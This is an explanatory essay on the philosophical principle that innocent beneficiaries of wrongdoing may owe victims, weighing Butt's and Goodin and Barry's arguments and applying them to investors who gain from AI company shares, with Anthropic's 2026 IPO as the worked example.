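# Benefiting from wrongdoing as a ground of responsibility for AI investors

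## How someone can benefit from a wrong without taking part in it

The beneficiary principle, which many writers call the beneficiary pays principle, is the claim in moral philosophy that gaining from another's wrong can by itself give a person duties to the victims, even if that person took no part in the wrong. Philosophers have debated it mainly in connection with racial discrimination, colonialism and climate change. A newer question is whether it applies to people who profit from shares in companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) dangerously. Anyone trying to answer that question has to reason from general literature that was not written about AI shareholders.

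The simplest cases have three parties. Suppose Ruth and Omar own restaurants on the same street, and an arsonist burns Ruth's down one night and vanishes. Ruth loses her livelihood. Omar slept through the fire and had never met the arsonist, but over the next year Ruth's old customers eat at his restaurant and his profits rise. The arsonist plainly owes Ruth, and the question is whether Omar does too. *Innocently Benefiting from Injustice*, a research proposal on the University of Oslo's website, uses a similar pair of restaurants. Omar is an innocent beneficiary: he did not contribute to the wrong or seek to gain from it, and he could have avoided the gain only by turning diners away.

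### Benefiting, helping and receiving stolen goods

Omar would owe Ruth something if he had hired the arsonist, because he would be a wrongdoer himself, or if he had hidden the man from the police, because he would have helped a wrongdoer. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, set all such cases aside at the outset. They cite William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who defined an accessory after the fact as someone who knows of a felony and "receives, relieves, comforts, or assists the felon". On Blackstone's view, even someone who helps only after the crime takes some part in it.

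Receiving stolen goods is a misleading comparison, though it is the one most people make. A fence who buys loot helps the thief turn the crime into cash, and he also holds something that belongs to somebody else. Either fact would explain why he owes the victim something, whether or not he gained. *Innocently Benefiting from Injustice* illustrates the point about ownership with a car. If a thief leaves your car in my driveway, I should give it back because it is yours, even if the car is a nuisance to me. Omar has nothing that belongs to Ruth, since she never owned her customers.

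The same proposal compares the beneficiary principle with two more familiar ones. Under the contribution principle, anyone who contributes to an injustice has special duties to put it right. Under the assistance principle, anyone who can help a victim in dire need with only moderate sacrifice should do so. The contribution principle doesn't apply to Omar, because he did not contribute to the injustice. If the fire left Ruth hungry, he ought to help her under the assistance principle, but the same is true of an equally prosperous baker two streets away who gained nothing from the fire. Defenders of the beneficiary principle have to show that Omar has a reason to pay that the baker lacks.

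### Restitution, compensation and disgorgement

Suppose the principle is right and Omar owes Ruth something. How much he owes depends on which remedy applies, and three remedies are easy to confuse. Say that in the year after the fire, Ruth is $100,000 worse off than she would have been without it, and Omar is $30,000 better off. Both sums are measured against a baseline, which is the situation without the wrong. Suppose also that before lighting the fire, the arsonist took a few cases of wine from Ruth's cellar and dumped them in Omar's yard.

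Restitution means returning to its owner the particular thing that somebody took or misdelivered, as Omar does when he carries the wine back. A duty of restitution can exist even when nobody has done wrong. In an example from Goodin and Barry, a delivery driver misreads a 1 as a 7 and leaves a neighbour's wine at number 7. Nobody has done wrong, but the householder there must still hand over the bottles.

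Compensation means making good the victim's loss, which here is $100,000. Goodin and Barry observe that in an ordinary dispute between a wrongdoer and a victim, the wrongdoer owes the whole loss, however little he made from the wrong. The arsonist therefore owes Ruth $100,000, even though he made nothing from the fire.

Disgorgement means giving up a wrongful gain, which is the part of a person's gain that comes from the wrong. The amount depends on what the holder gained. Omar would give up $30,000, and if he paid it to Ruth, she would still be $70,000 short. If Omar, as the only restaurateur left on the street, instead raised his prices and gained $150,000, full disgorgement would produce $50,000 more than Ruth lost, and someone would have to decide where the surplus goes. Goodin and Barry liken compensation to tort law, which focuses on the victim's losses, and disgorgement to the criminal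 law's treatment of the proceeds of crime.

### From preferential hiring to reparations

The modern debate began in 1973, when the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published "Preferential Hiring", a defence of favouring Black and female candidates for academic posts. The obvious objection was that the burden would fall on young white men who had excluded nobody. Thomson granted that few if any of them had individually wronged anyone, but she replied that "they have profited from the wrongs the community did" (quoted in Daniel Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice*). She thought that some had gained directly, for instance from admissions policies that kept rivals out, and that the others had at least gained the confidence that comes from not having their standing questioned.

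Robert Fullinwider argued in a 1975 reply that Thomson had slid from the principle that whoever commits a wrong must pay for it to the different principle that whoever benefits from a wrong must pay for it. He thought the second principle was false. In his example, a man pays for a new driveway, but his enemy tricks the paving crew into laying it at a neighbour's house while the neighbour is out. Fullinwider thought the neighbour owed the man nothing. But he was readier to accept a duty when someone willingly takes the benefits of a wrong. This matters for investors because a person who could have avoided a gain but chose to take it is a voluntary beneficiary, and people who buy AI shares usually choose to buy them.

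Interest in the question grew in the 2000s, when philosophers turned to wrongs whose perpetrators were long dead. Butt notes that it has become common to claim that Western nations owe compensation to their former colonies because they still benefit from colonialism or slavery. He defends the underlying idea that people can acquire duties from benefits they never sought. Others applied the principle to climate policy and international trade. In all these disputes, it appeals largely for a practical reason, which is that the people who did the damage are dead, cannot pay, or refuse to, while many of those who gained from it are alive and well off.

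### How an AI investor gains

An investor can fund an AI company directly or buy shares from an existing shareholder. Investors did both in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company sold about 1.103 billion of them and received about $91.6 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold the remaining 23.6 million and received the roughly $2 billion that buyers paid for them. Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

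The public shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. When an investor buys them there, in what is called a secondary purchase, the money ordinarily goes to another investor rather than the company.

Shareholders gain from dividends, which the company pays them in cash, and from a rise in the share price. Anthropic apparently plans no dividends soon, but the evidence is thin. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026) relays a post on X by the prediction market Kalshi about the company's filing. If the post is right, Anthropic's shareholders can for now gain only from a rise in the share price, and they can lose that gain if the price falls before they sell.

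The first-day gain for people who bought in the offering disappeared within a week. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, the stock touched $115.10 on its first day, fell below the $83 offering price on 24 November and as low as $73.85 the next day, and then climbed to a record $122.18 on 3 December. Two imaginary investors, Helen and Tom, each bought 1,000 shares. Helen bought hers from Anthropic in the offering for $83,000, and at the December record she has a paper gain of $39,180. Tom bought his on the exchange at the November low and sold at the record, making $48,330 in cash, before tax and fees, in eight days. Tom gained more than Helen, although Anthropic received no money from him.

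The large holdings are mostly on paper too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) put Amazon's stake at about $159 billion at the offering price and Google's at about $149 billion. Each company's gain is the value of its stake minus what it paid. Anthropic's seven co-founders each planned to sell around $260 million of stock in the offering and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The founders run the company, so whatever they may owe for its conduct does not depend on the beneficiary principle.

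Financial Express reported a value of around $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at the offering price, and CNA reported roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December, when the share price was 47 per cent higher. These figures can only be consistent if they use different share counts. The $1.5 trillion fits a count of all shares, including those that staff and others may still acquire, while CNA's figure fits a count of the shares already issued. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure the rise in Anthropic's value.

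OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is not listed on any stock exchange. Its last clearly completed funding round, in March 2026, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. More than $3 billion of that came from private individuals through their banks, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament* (2026). Reports of later funding rely largely on unnamed sources and disagree. The Financial Times, citing six unnamed people, reported on 1 December that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, after hoping in September for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays that report, adds that the round had not closed. Three days later, a Wall Street Journal story, carried as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), gave $1.25 trillion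 as the valuation from OpenAI's latest financing, without citing a source. It is safer to treat $852 billion as the last firm valuation and $1.25 trillion as an asking price.

The Financial Times also reports that OpenAI filed for an IPO in June and now aims to list in the first half of 2027. According to Business Today, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company delayed the listing to address safety concerns. Until OpenAI lists, an investor's gain is an estimate based on private deals, and is much harder to determine than Tom's.

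### Why benefit matters as a separate ground

Suppose an AI company has wronged people by developing its systems dangerously, and that Tom traded its shares as he traded Anthropic's. He contributed little, if anything, to its conduct. He gave it no money, and although he had votes, at Anthropic they would have counted for very little. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a structure in which each public share has one vote, while a single share held by the founders' own company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. An independent trust elects most of the directors.

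Tom did have some indirect effect. Demand from secondary buyers supports the share price, and a high price makes it easier for a company to sell new shares later and to pay its staff in stock. That effect may be considerable across the whole market, but Tom held only 1,000 shares for eight days, so his part in it was close to nothing. Even Helen, who did give money to the company, supplied only about $1 of every $1.1 million that Anthropic raised from the public.

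If responsibility depended on contribution, either of them would therefore bear very little of it. *Innocently Benefiting from Injustice* describes the same difficulty in the debate over world poverty. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that citizens of rich democracies contribute to poverty abroad through the global rules that their governments uphold. Critics reply that one person's taxes, shopping and occasional votes make no meaningful difference. The proposal's answer is that it seems easier to show that these citizens benefit from the rules than that they help to impose them. Shareholders are in much the same position, except that their gains are easier to count. As more investors join, each one's part in funding a company of a given size shrinks, but the profit on 1,000 shares at a given price stays the same.

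Colonial governors are dead, but an AI company that caused a disaster might still be in business. Its victims would naturally turn to it first, though it might not have enough money to compensate them. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited by International Business Times, Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that it could not get insurance to cover them. Company law generally protects shareholders from the company's debts beyond what they paid for their shares, and Tom has already sold his. If he owes the victims more than any well-off stranger does, it is almost certainly because of what he gained.

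## Butt's argument that innocent beneficiaries owe the victims

Daniel Butt, writing as a political theorist at Oxford, argued for the beneficiary principle in 2007 and returned to it in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014). By then he had found that his examples sharply divided audiences, and much of the later paper is about how to persuade people who found them unconvincing.

### The island and a fifth kind of connection

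The 2007 paper starts from a question that another political philosopher, David Miller, raised in 2001. Miller asked who in particular should help when people are badly off and somebody ought to help them, which he called the problem of remedial responsibility. He took it for granted that someone should help, because he had in mind cases like malnourished Iraqi children. He thought that four kinds of connection could pick out the right person: causing the harm, being morally to blame for it, being able to put it right, and belonging to the same community as the victim. When these pick out different people, he said, we can only weigh them by intuition.

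Butt accepts all this and adds a fifth connection, which is having benefited from whatever put the victim in need. In his example, four people, A, B, C and D, each farm a quarter of a remote island and have almost no contact. Each needs 200 kilos of the island's only crop to live through the year. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others do just enough work to grow 200. Then D secretly diverts an underground river towards her own land and gets the engineering wrong. Her crop fails and so does C's, but B, who knew nothing about it, harvests 400 kilos. D kills herself. C will die unless A or B gives her 200 kilos.

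Ability to help is the only one of Miller's four connections that distinguishes A from B, and A has more to spare. Butt finds it hard to accept that A should therefore be the one to help C. A worked for her surplus, whereas B got hers from the same event that ruined C. If B gives C 200 kilos, she still has the 200 she would have grown if D had left the river alone.

The example is less decisive than it looks. Knight (2013) points out in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* that luck egalitarians would also choose B. They think it unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of risks they never chose to run, and B's extra crop was pure luck. C's desperation also affects our judgment, because everyone agrees that somebody must feed her. Most victims of wrongdoing are not starving, and we usually leave losses with the people who suffer them unless there is a good reason to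 shift them. Butt needed a case in which the only possible reason to shift the loss was that someone else had gained.

### The hedge case

Butt's best attempt at such a case is in his 2014 paper, where he adapts Fullinwider's story of the misdirected driveway. Frank and Joan are neighbours with large, unruly hedges. While Frank is on holiday, Joan hires a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock, and leaves out instructions and £1,000 in payment. An enemy of Joan's swaps the instructions for a note that describes Frank's hedge, and the topiarist cuts that one instead. Joan has lost £1,000 and still has an unruly hedge, while Frank's hedge is now shaped like a peacock.

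Frank had wanted one. Before he went away, he wrote to the same topiarist offering £1,000 for the same job, but he forgot to post the letter. He is delighted when he comes home. When someone knocks, he assumes it is the topiarist and goes to the door with £1,000 in an envelope. It is Joan, who explains what happened and asks him for the envelope.

Almost every detail of the example rules out either another reason for Frank to pay or an excuse for not paying. He was away, so he couldn't have stopped the work and didn't quietly accept it. He had nothing to do with the forged note. Joan is not destitute, so he can't owe her the money simply because she needs help. Trimming a hedge leaves Frank with no materials to return. Butt explains in a note that he used a hedge instead of a driveway because someone might say the paving materials still belonged to the neighbour who had paid for them.

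The letter and the envelope remove Frank's excuses for not paying. He can't complain that Joan is charging him for something he never wanted, because he had already decided that a peacock was worth £1,000 to him. If he pays, he will be no worse off by his own judgment than if the enemy had left the note alone, and Joan will recover exactly what she lost. He also has the cash in hand, so paying won't disrupt his plans.

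Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, consider a case without that last detail. A man has saved $2,000 for a new driveway. He comes home to find one already laid, with a note describing it as a gift from a friend, and he spends his savings on a holiday with his partner. Then he learns that his neighbour paid for the work. Lawyers call spending of this kind a change of position, and it can weaken or defeat a claim for the money. Barry and Wiens still think he owes the neighbour something, perhaps whatever he would have paid for the holiday if he had already spent $2,000 on the driveway.

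Some readers told Butt that Frank seems to owe the money because the unposted letter is a kind of half-made contract. Butt disagrees, but he offers a version without the letter. Frank has no plans for his own hedge but knows that Joan has plans for hers. When he gets back, he mistakes his hedge for Joan's, admires it, and decides to order one like it if the price is under £2,000. Joan can also be a stranger who lives some distance away, in case being neighbours creates duties of its own.

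Even with these changes, restitution could still explain why Frank would owe Joan. She paid for the work he is enjoying, so he arguably holds something of hers, namely the value of a service she bought. Barry and Wiens note that sceptics have tried to explain the duties of beneficiaries as restitution, and the hedge case can't refute them if restitution covers value as well as objects. Omar's case is a better test because Ruth did not pay for his customers' dinners, but it is also a harder case for Butt.

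### From condemning the wrong to paying for it

Someone who thinks that Frank may keep his money needs a reason to change their mind. Butt offers two, one mainly in each paper. Together they make roughly this argument:

1. The beneficiary did not choose to receive the gain, but he does choose whether to keep it.
2. Anyone who condemns a wrong should help to reverse its effects, as long as this leaves him no worse off than if the wrong had never happened.
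3. A beneficiary who refuses to do so takes advantage of the victim, and that is wrong.
4. So if the wrongdoer does not put things right, the beneficiary should use his gain to compensate the victim.

The first premise answers the complaint that nobody should have to pay for something that merely happened to him. It holds only for gains that a person can give up. Butt accepts that people can't undo their own existence, even if they exist because of a historic injustice. Thomson's young men could hardly have handed over their self-confidence either, though people can give up money more easily. But the premise alone doesn't show that beneficiaries owe the victims anything, since the equally prosperous baker two streets from Ruth also chooses to keep his money.

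The 2007 paper centres on the second premise. If we call an act unjust but won't undo its effects because they suit us, Butt writes, "The refusal undermines the condemnation." He imagines an unknown enemy who tampers with a will, so that an estate goes to the wrong heir. This heir tells the intended one how sorry she is but keeps the estate. In 2014 he adds the example of someone who tells a child that the local bully was wrong to steal his ball and throw it over the fence, but then refuses to give the ball back.

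Both of these people sound insincere, but there is a simpler reason they should hand things over. The ball belongs to the child, and the parents meant the other heir to have the estate. Omar could say without hypocrisy that the fire was a crime, that he wishes it had never happened and that the arsonist should pay for it.

The second premise singles out people who gained because of its proviso about being no worse off. The baker condemns the arson as sincerely as Omar does, and a payment from him would help Ruth just as much. But paying would leave the baker worse off than if there had been no fire, whereas Omar can pay up to $30,000 and be no worse off. The trouble is that the premise then picks out Omar because he can help at no net cost. A critic could reply that Omar's gain affects only how much we may ask of him, and that the reason for asking anything is Ruth's loss.

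Butt has a partial answer. He describes the gain and the loss as distortions of a fair distribution, and he thinks corrective justice, the part of justice concerned with undoing wrongs, should reverse both. On this view, Omar's extra $30,000 is one of the distortions. But the answer will persuade only people who already believe that an innocent person's profits can be a distortion, and Fullinwider's supporters do not.

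The third premise has a similar weakness. Taking advantage of someone usually means doing something to them, and Frank has only stood at his door. Butt replies that a passive refusal can be enough. He says that someone who fails to stop a robbery can still be to blame, even though robbing the shop is worse. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Frank's refusal is this kind of failure. It is unfair for him to keep the £1,000 only if Joan ought to have it, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Knight similarly objects that writers who call beneficiaries free riders still have to explain why free riders owe more than people who were lucky in some other way. Butt allows that this sort of reasoning might only explain why some people have the intuition, without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

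If the argument succeeds, Frank is innocent when he opens the door but may not remain so. Butt thinks that if Frank learns what happened, sees that nobody else is likely to pay and still keeps the money, he is acting unjustly towards Joan. He may then owe her more than he did at the start.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

Many critics reject the conclusion regardless of the premises, because they don't believe unrequested benefits can create duties. Butt took the title of his 2014 paper from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who once received a bill for house repairs he had not agreed to. Hume argued in court that if he had to pay, tradesmen could repair whatever they liked in Edinburgh and charge the owners. Fullinwider's driveway example is a modern version of the same objection.

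Butt also counts Nahshon Perez's book *Freedom from Past Injustices* (2012) and Norbert Anwander's article *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005) among the opposition. Anwander denies Pogge's claim that we have a negative duty (a duty to refrain) not to profit from injustice. He also denies that "compensation" is the right word for what beneficiaries should do. But he allows that benefiting from harm can generate positive duties, so he does not fully side with Fullinwider. Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the principle altogether, both in climate policy and in general.

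Hume's case differs from Joan's because the contractor chose to do the work without an agreement, and nobody wronged him. If he could collect payment, other tradesmen would have a reason to impose their services on people. Joan took no such risk, and the forger gains nothing if Frank pays her.

Hume also faced a bill for work he might have valued at much less than it cost. Butt thinks Fullinwider's example is persuasive because it raises the same worry. Suppose the driveway cost the neighbour £500 and added nothing to the value of the house where the crew laid it. The owner likes it but would have refused to buy it for £500. If he has to pay the full cost, he becomes a victim himself. But suppose he would gladly have paid £200 for the same job. Then he can give the neighbour £200 and be no worse off. Fullinwider showed at most that the owner does not owe £500, so he may still owe £200.

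A stricter critic will say that even £200 is too much, because people acquire special duties only by doing something voluntarily. Butt answers with cases of easy rescue. He quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who imagines a man lounging beside a swimming pool while a child drowns within arm's reach. Most people think the man has a duty to pull the child out, though he never volunteered for it. This is a good reply to the claim that all such duties must be voluntary. It gives less support to the beneficiary principle, because the man's duty has nothing to do with any gain and would fall on anyone sitting there. A child's life also matters much more than £1,000.

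Some libertarians accept the consequence and deny that the man has a duty. Butt suggests that their real objection is to force. Someone who promises to stand on one leg for an hour may have a moral obligation to try, but nobody may use force to stop him from going shopping instead. Butt borrows Peter Vallentyne's distinction between two libertarian views. The stronger view is that people have no duties to aid others except those they took on voluntarily, and the weaker view is only that they have no other *enforceable* duties to aid. Someone who holds the weaker view can agree that Frank has a duty to pay Joan while denying that anyone may force him to pay.

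Butt adds that even if force would be justified in principle, it might be unwise to give the state that power, since courts could miscalculate what beneficiaries owe and leave them with a net loss. He leaves open both whether force is justified and whether the state should have the power to use it. Bazargan-Forward (2020), in *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, states the principle more strongly, as a "directed, enforceable duty" to compensate the victim. A directed duty is owed to a particular person, and neglecting it wrongs that person.

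For readers who still object to the word "obligation", Butt offers a modified principle about blame. He proposes that people can be morally blameworthy if they involuntarily receive benefits from a wrong that harmed others and fail to give up those benefits as compensation. He thinks that anyone who would seriously criticize Frank for shutting the door has already accepted this. He says that, enforcement aside, whether we speak of blame or obligation is largely a matter of wording.

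The difference may matter more to Joan than he suggests. Murphy says that the man by the pool is "moral slime" but violates no right of the child's. If Frank is like that man, people may think badly of Frank, but it doesn't follow that he owes the £1,000 to *Joan*. The modified principle is easier to accept partly because it leaves open whether he owes it to her, and a victim who wants to claim money from a beneficiary needs the stronger version.

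### When the duty arises and where it stops

Butt holds that the duty to compensate victims falls first on the wrongdoer. In 2014 he lists the cases in which beneficiaries owe compensation instead: the wrongdoer is dead, lacks the money, or would fall below a decent minimum by paying. In 2007 he also included wrongdoers who are simply unwilling to pay. A solvent AI company that fought its victims in court would meet the 2007 condition, but it would not clearly meet any on the 2014 list. The order of payment is also not entirely fixed. Butt points out that a minor wrong can have enormous consequences, so that a third party makes a fortune and the wrongdoer makes nothing. It is not obvious that the wrongdoer should then bear the whole cost.

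The beneficiary owes no more than he gained from the wrong, and he owes nothing once the victim has recovered her loss. If G is the wrongful gain, L is the victim's loss and P is what she has already received from others, a sole beneficiary owes at most the smaller of G and L − P. If the arsonist pays Ruth $80,000 of the $100,000 she lost, Omar owes at most $20,000 of his $30,000 gain. If the arsonist pays her the full $100,000, Omar keeps his whole gain. If Omar had instead gained $150,000 by raising his prices, he would still owe at most $100,000, so there would be no surplus beyond Ruth's loss to allocate.

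Butt's principle concerns repairing the harm to victims, so Omar can keep the money even though it came from a crime. Butt does not ask people to throw away tainted gains when this would help nobody. Barry and Wiens reach a similar result in a case where a thief sells a stolen car, gives the cash to an innocent friend and later compensates the owner in full. The friend no longer owes the owner anything. If the government, rather than the thief, had compensated the owner, the friend might owe the government.

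When a wrong benefits thousands of people a little, Butt says that they share a collective duty to put the situation right, but he concedes that this duty may be onerous or even impossible to carry out. He suggests that this may be an argument for a state scheme to compensate victims of crime. He also thinks that a beneficiary's reasons to pay are stronger if the wrongdoer acted to benefit that particular person, and that they cover only what he calls the "automatic effects" of the wrong. In 2014 he extended the argument, more tentatively, to losses that nobody wrongly caused.

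### Why money is easier to measure than a hedge

Butt doubts that courts could enforce duties like Frank's, because they would have to know how much the peacock was worth to him. Frank's unposted letter shows the reader this, but most defendants will not have written one. The owner of the new driveway could say that he liked the old one better, and nobody could prove him wrong. Lawyers call this the problem of subjective devaluation. Peter Birks, a legal scholar whom Butt quotes, gives the example of perming poodles, which some owners like and others can't stand. Butt therefore treats the principle mainly as a guide to conscience. People should ask themselves honestly how much they have gained, though they can be mistaken, for instance if a driveway they dislike has raised the price of their house.

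Butt is more hopeful about large groups. A nation has no personal tastes to take into account, so we can judge whether it benefited from past injustice by its general prosperity or life expectancy. We can likewise assess how well a corporation is doing in material terms. Butt also thinks that compulsion may be easier to justify for groups, because a community can debate democratically whether to hold itself liable for what its predecessors did.

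Butt does not discuss shareholders, but his reasons for doubting the courts seem to apply to them only weakly. He accepts Birks's view that someone who receives money can't ordinarily deny that he is better off, because money is "the very measure of enrichment". Tom took his profit in cash, so he could not plausibly say it was worth nothing to him. Helen's gain is still on paper, but a quoted price shows what she could get for her shares today, whatever she feels about the company. OpenAI's unlisted shares are harder to value because information is lacking, not because tastes differ.

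The share price shows how much an investor gained in total, but a court would still have to work out how much of that came from a wrong, and what to do if the investor had already spent the money. Tom might plead a change of position, like the man who took his partner on holiday. Barry and Wiens would refuse him that defence if he had even suspected that something was wrong with the source of the gain. He might have, since people who trade AI shares tend to read the news about the companies they buy.

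## Goodin and Barry's argument that wrongful gains must be given up

If the arsonist repays everything Ruth lost, Butt lets Omar keep his extra profits. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, both philosophers at the Australian National University when they wrote their joint paper, think a beneficiary should still give up a wrongful gain because of where it came from. The money should go to the victim where possible, but they insist that giving it up matters in its own right.

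### The bribe

In Goodin and Barry's running example, a father bribes an official to admit his son, whom we can call Martin, to Harvard. Harvard would certainly have rejected Martin otherwise, and his life goes much better because he went there. At 50, while settling his late father's estate, Martin finds the letters and the cancelled cheque that reveal the bribe. In Harvard's archives he finds the name of the applicant who was next on the waiting list, whom we can call Carl. Carl was distraught at the rejection, became a car mechanic, has been in and out of jail, and has had an unhappy life.

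In this version, Martin can't return an education, let alone Carl's last 30 years, so literal restitution is impossible. Goodin and Barry think he should still make it up to Carl, and that he has more reason to do so than if a clerk had admitted him by mistake. On their view, a beneficiary can owe a victim something even when he has no particular thing to return.

Carl arguably has a claim on the father's estate before Martin inherits any of it, and that claim alone could explain why Martin should pay him. The example would be clearer if the father had died penniless.

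On Goodin and Barry's view, Martin did nothing wrong by receiving the benefits, but he must give them up as soon as practicable once he discovers that they came from a wrong or has solid grounds for suspecting a bribe. If he keeps them after that, he commits a wrong of his own. He should also take all reasonable measures to find out whether he gained from a wrong and who suffered by it, so he can't protect himself by leaving his father's letters unread.

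Goodin and Barry add that Carl has an "enforceable claim" to Martin's gain and no comparable claim against other people. Butt leaves open whether anyone may use force to collect. Goodin and Barry treat the duty as a fairly strong presumption that other moral considerations can sometimes override. A modest burden on Martin, or some modest good he could do with the money instead, isn't enough to override it.

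He owes the cash equivalent of what Harvard was worth to *him*. This includes the education and anything he could not have got without it, such as a higher income, useful connections and perhaps even his spouse. If he hated Harvard and got nothing out of it, he owes nothing as a beneficiary, though Carl may still deserve compensation from someone else.

### Ten bribes and a thousand names

Now suppose that ten students got in through bribes. The files show which ten applicants were next in line, but nobody can tell who displaced whom. Goodin and Barry would have the ten beneficiaries pool what they owe in a fund for the ten victims. The fund might pay the victims equally or give more to those whose lives have gone worst. Martin doesn't know which victim lost a place to him, but that hardly matters, because the ten beneficiaries together are paying all the victims and nobody else.

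In a harder version, Martin is again the only one who got in through a bribe, but a fire has destroyed the waiting list. He can find the names of 1,000 rejected applicants, only one of whom Harvard would have admitted in his place. Goodin and Barry say that he may not know whom to pay, but he still has a duty to give up the benefits. They compare this duty to the Proceeds of Crime Act, which applies whether or not there are identifiable victims who could get the money back.

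The comparison is imperfect because one reason to confiscate the proceeds of crime is that criminals shouldn't profit from what they did, and Martin isn't a criminal. It is also unclear what he should do with the money. If his gain was $100,000 and he divides it equally among the 1,000, the real victim gets $100 and the other $99,900 goes to people who lost nothing through the bribe. Goodin and Barry could say that this is only a problem about where to send the money. But someone who thinks the whole point of paying is to help the victim will see little point in this payment.

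Their most controversial version reverses the numbers, so that ten students got in through bribes and Harvard rejected only one applicant that year. She would have got in if any one of the ten had not. Suppose each of the ten gained $100,000 and she lost the same amount. A system designed only to compensate her would collect $100,000 in total from one or more of them. Goodin and Barry would collect the whole $1 million. They wouldn't give it all to her, since she would then be profiting from the injustice done to her. The remaining $900,000 could go towards preventing bribery or into a fund to compensate victims in years when they outnumber beneficiaries.

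Goodin and Barry reason that people should not owe less for doing wrong because more people are doing it, and presumably the same holds for keeping the gains. They add that if each beneficiary owed less when there were more of them, wrongdoers could reduce that amount by recruiting other wrongdoers. This worry about incentives is sensible for fathers who bribe officials for their sons' sake, because a father who expects his son to lose the benefit has less reason to pay the bribe. It has much less force when the wrongdoer doesn't care about the beneficiary. The man who burned down Ruth's restaurant had no interest in Omar's profits, so the prospect of Omar losing them would not have deterred him.

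In an endnote, Goodin and Barry go further and say the ten should give up their gains even if Harvard had made the class ten places larger, so that nobody lost a place. This is hard to reconcile with their view elsewhere that people can keep gains that are merely incidental to a wrong. Their reason for that view is that nothing taken from the victims has passed to the people who gain. If the class grew, nothing was taken from any applicant either. Perhaps Harvard itself was the victim, because a corrupt official sold places that weren't his to sell. If not, Goodin and Barry need another explanation of why these gains are wrongful.

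Barry came to think that arguments of this kind needed limits. He and Wiens complain that philosophers have concentrated on showing that benefiting from wrongdoing can create duties, and have neglected cases in which it is implausible to assign such duties to the beneficiaries.

### Why disgorgement needs less information

Goodin had already argued for giving up wrongful gains in a 2013 article, *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*. In their joint paper, Goodin and Barry rely on it for the claims that the holder of a wrongful gain should give it up even when the victim doesn't need the money, and that the total to be given up may far exceed what the victims lost. Butt cites the same article as an example of a view he is not defending, that it is wrong to go on benefiting from wrongdoing when one could avoid it.

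Goodin was writing about historical wrongs, where the records are often poor and the people involved have died. He thinks disgorgement has an advantage there because it requires less information than the other remedies. For restitution, we have to know what somebody took and who owns it now. For compensation, we have to know who the victims are and how much better their lives would have gone without the wrong. For disgorgement, we only have to know who has a gain, that it came from a wrong, and how large it is.

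In the Harvard cases, to compensate Carl, someone would have to estimate how he would have done with a Harvard degree and how much of his later trouble was his own fault. If the waiting list has burned, they can't even identify him. Martin can work out his own gain without knowing any of this.

But he still has to compare his life with the one he would have had at another college, which is not easy. Disgorgement removes the uncertainty about victims, but it can still be unclear how much a beneficiary gained. Similarly, a shareholder's total profit is usually easy to find, but the part that came from a wrong may be very hard to identify.

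### A small gain and a large loss

In the last version, Martin struggles at Harvard, is too timid to use the opportunities it offers, and ends up only slightly better off. Say he gains $5,000 and Carl loses $100,000. Goodin and Barry think Martin then owes Carl only $5,000 as a beneficiary, and Butt sets the same upper limit. Unlike the earlier versions, this one separates how much Martin must give up from how much Carl should receive.

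Someone must bear the other $95,000. The father should pay it if he can, and after him anyone who was complicit in the bribe or otherwise contributed to it. If there is nobody like that, Carl might fairly bear some of the loss himself. For example, if he could have done nearly as well by applying to Swarthmore, another very good college, and didn't bother, then perhaps he should bear the rest of the loss.

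Otherwise, Goodin and Barry suggest that the public should pay, because each person pays very little if the cost is spread over millions. They don't claim that taxpayers deserve to bear the cost any more than Martin or Carl does. They also argue that people who didn't yet know whether they would be victims or beneficiaries would rationally agree to such a scheme, because a small tax would protect them against a large loss.

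This last argument, which appeals to insurance, supports public compensation for accidents as well as for wrongdoing, because people who didn't know their own future would want insurance against falling off a ladder as much as against being cheated. Goodin and Barry, however, think the public should be readier to cover losses from wrongdoing. They point out that many countries compensate victims of crime from public funds, while New Zealand is the only one they know of with a general scheme for accidents. To justify treating victims of wrongs differently, they need a separate reason, such as a community's responsibility for preventing wrongs.

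The public scheme also makes it harder to distinguish corrective justice from distributive justice, which concerns fair shares across a society. Goodin and Barry say they are concerned only with corrective justice. According to *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025), both supporters and critics of the beneficiary principle commonly assume that it belongs to corrective justice, but it is defensible only as a matter of distributive justice. If that is right, it would presumably matter how well off Martin and Carl are overall, not just how much each gained or lost from the bribe.

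### A 30 per cent chance of a bribe

Goodin and Barry give two reasons why a beneficiary might owe less than his full gain. One is that he may not be sure it was wrongful. Suppose Martin finds letters that hint at a bribe, but no cheque. He values his Harvard education at $100,000 and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he got it through a bribe. He could give up a share of the gain in proportion to that chance:

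0.30 × $100,000 = $30,000

Goodin and Barry accept that other answers are defensible, but they think he should ordinarily give up something. A civil court would more likely ask whether there was probably a bribe, and if the chance of one was only 30 per cent, it would order him to pay nothing.

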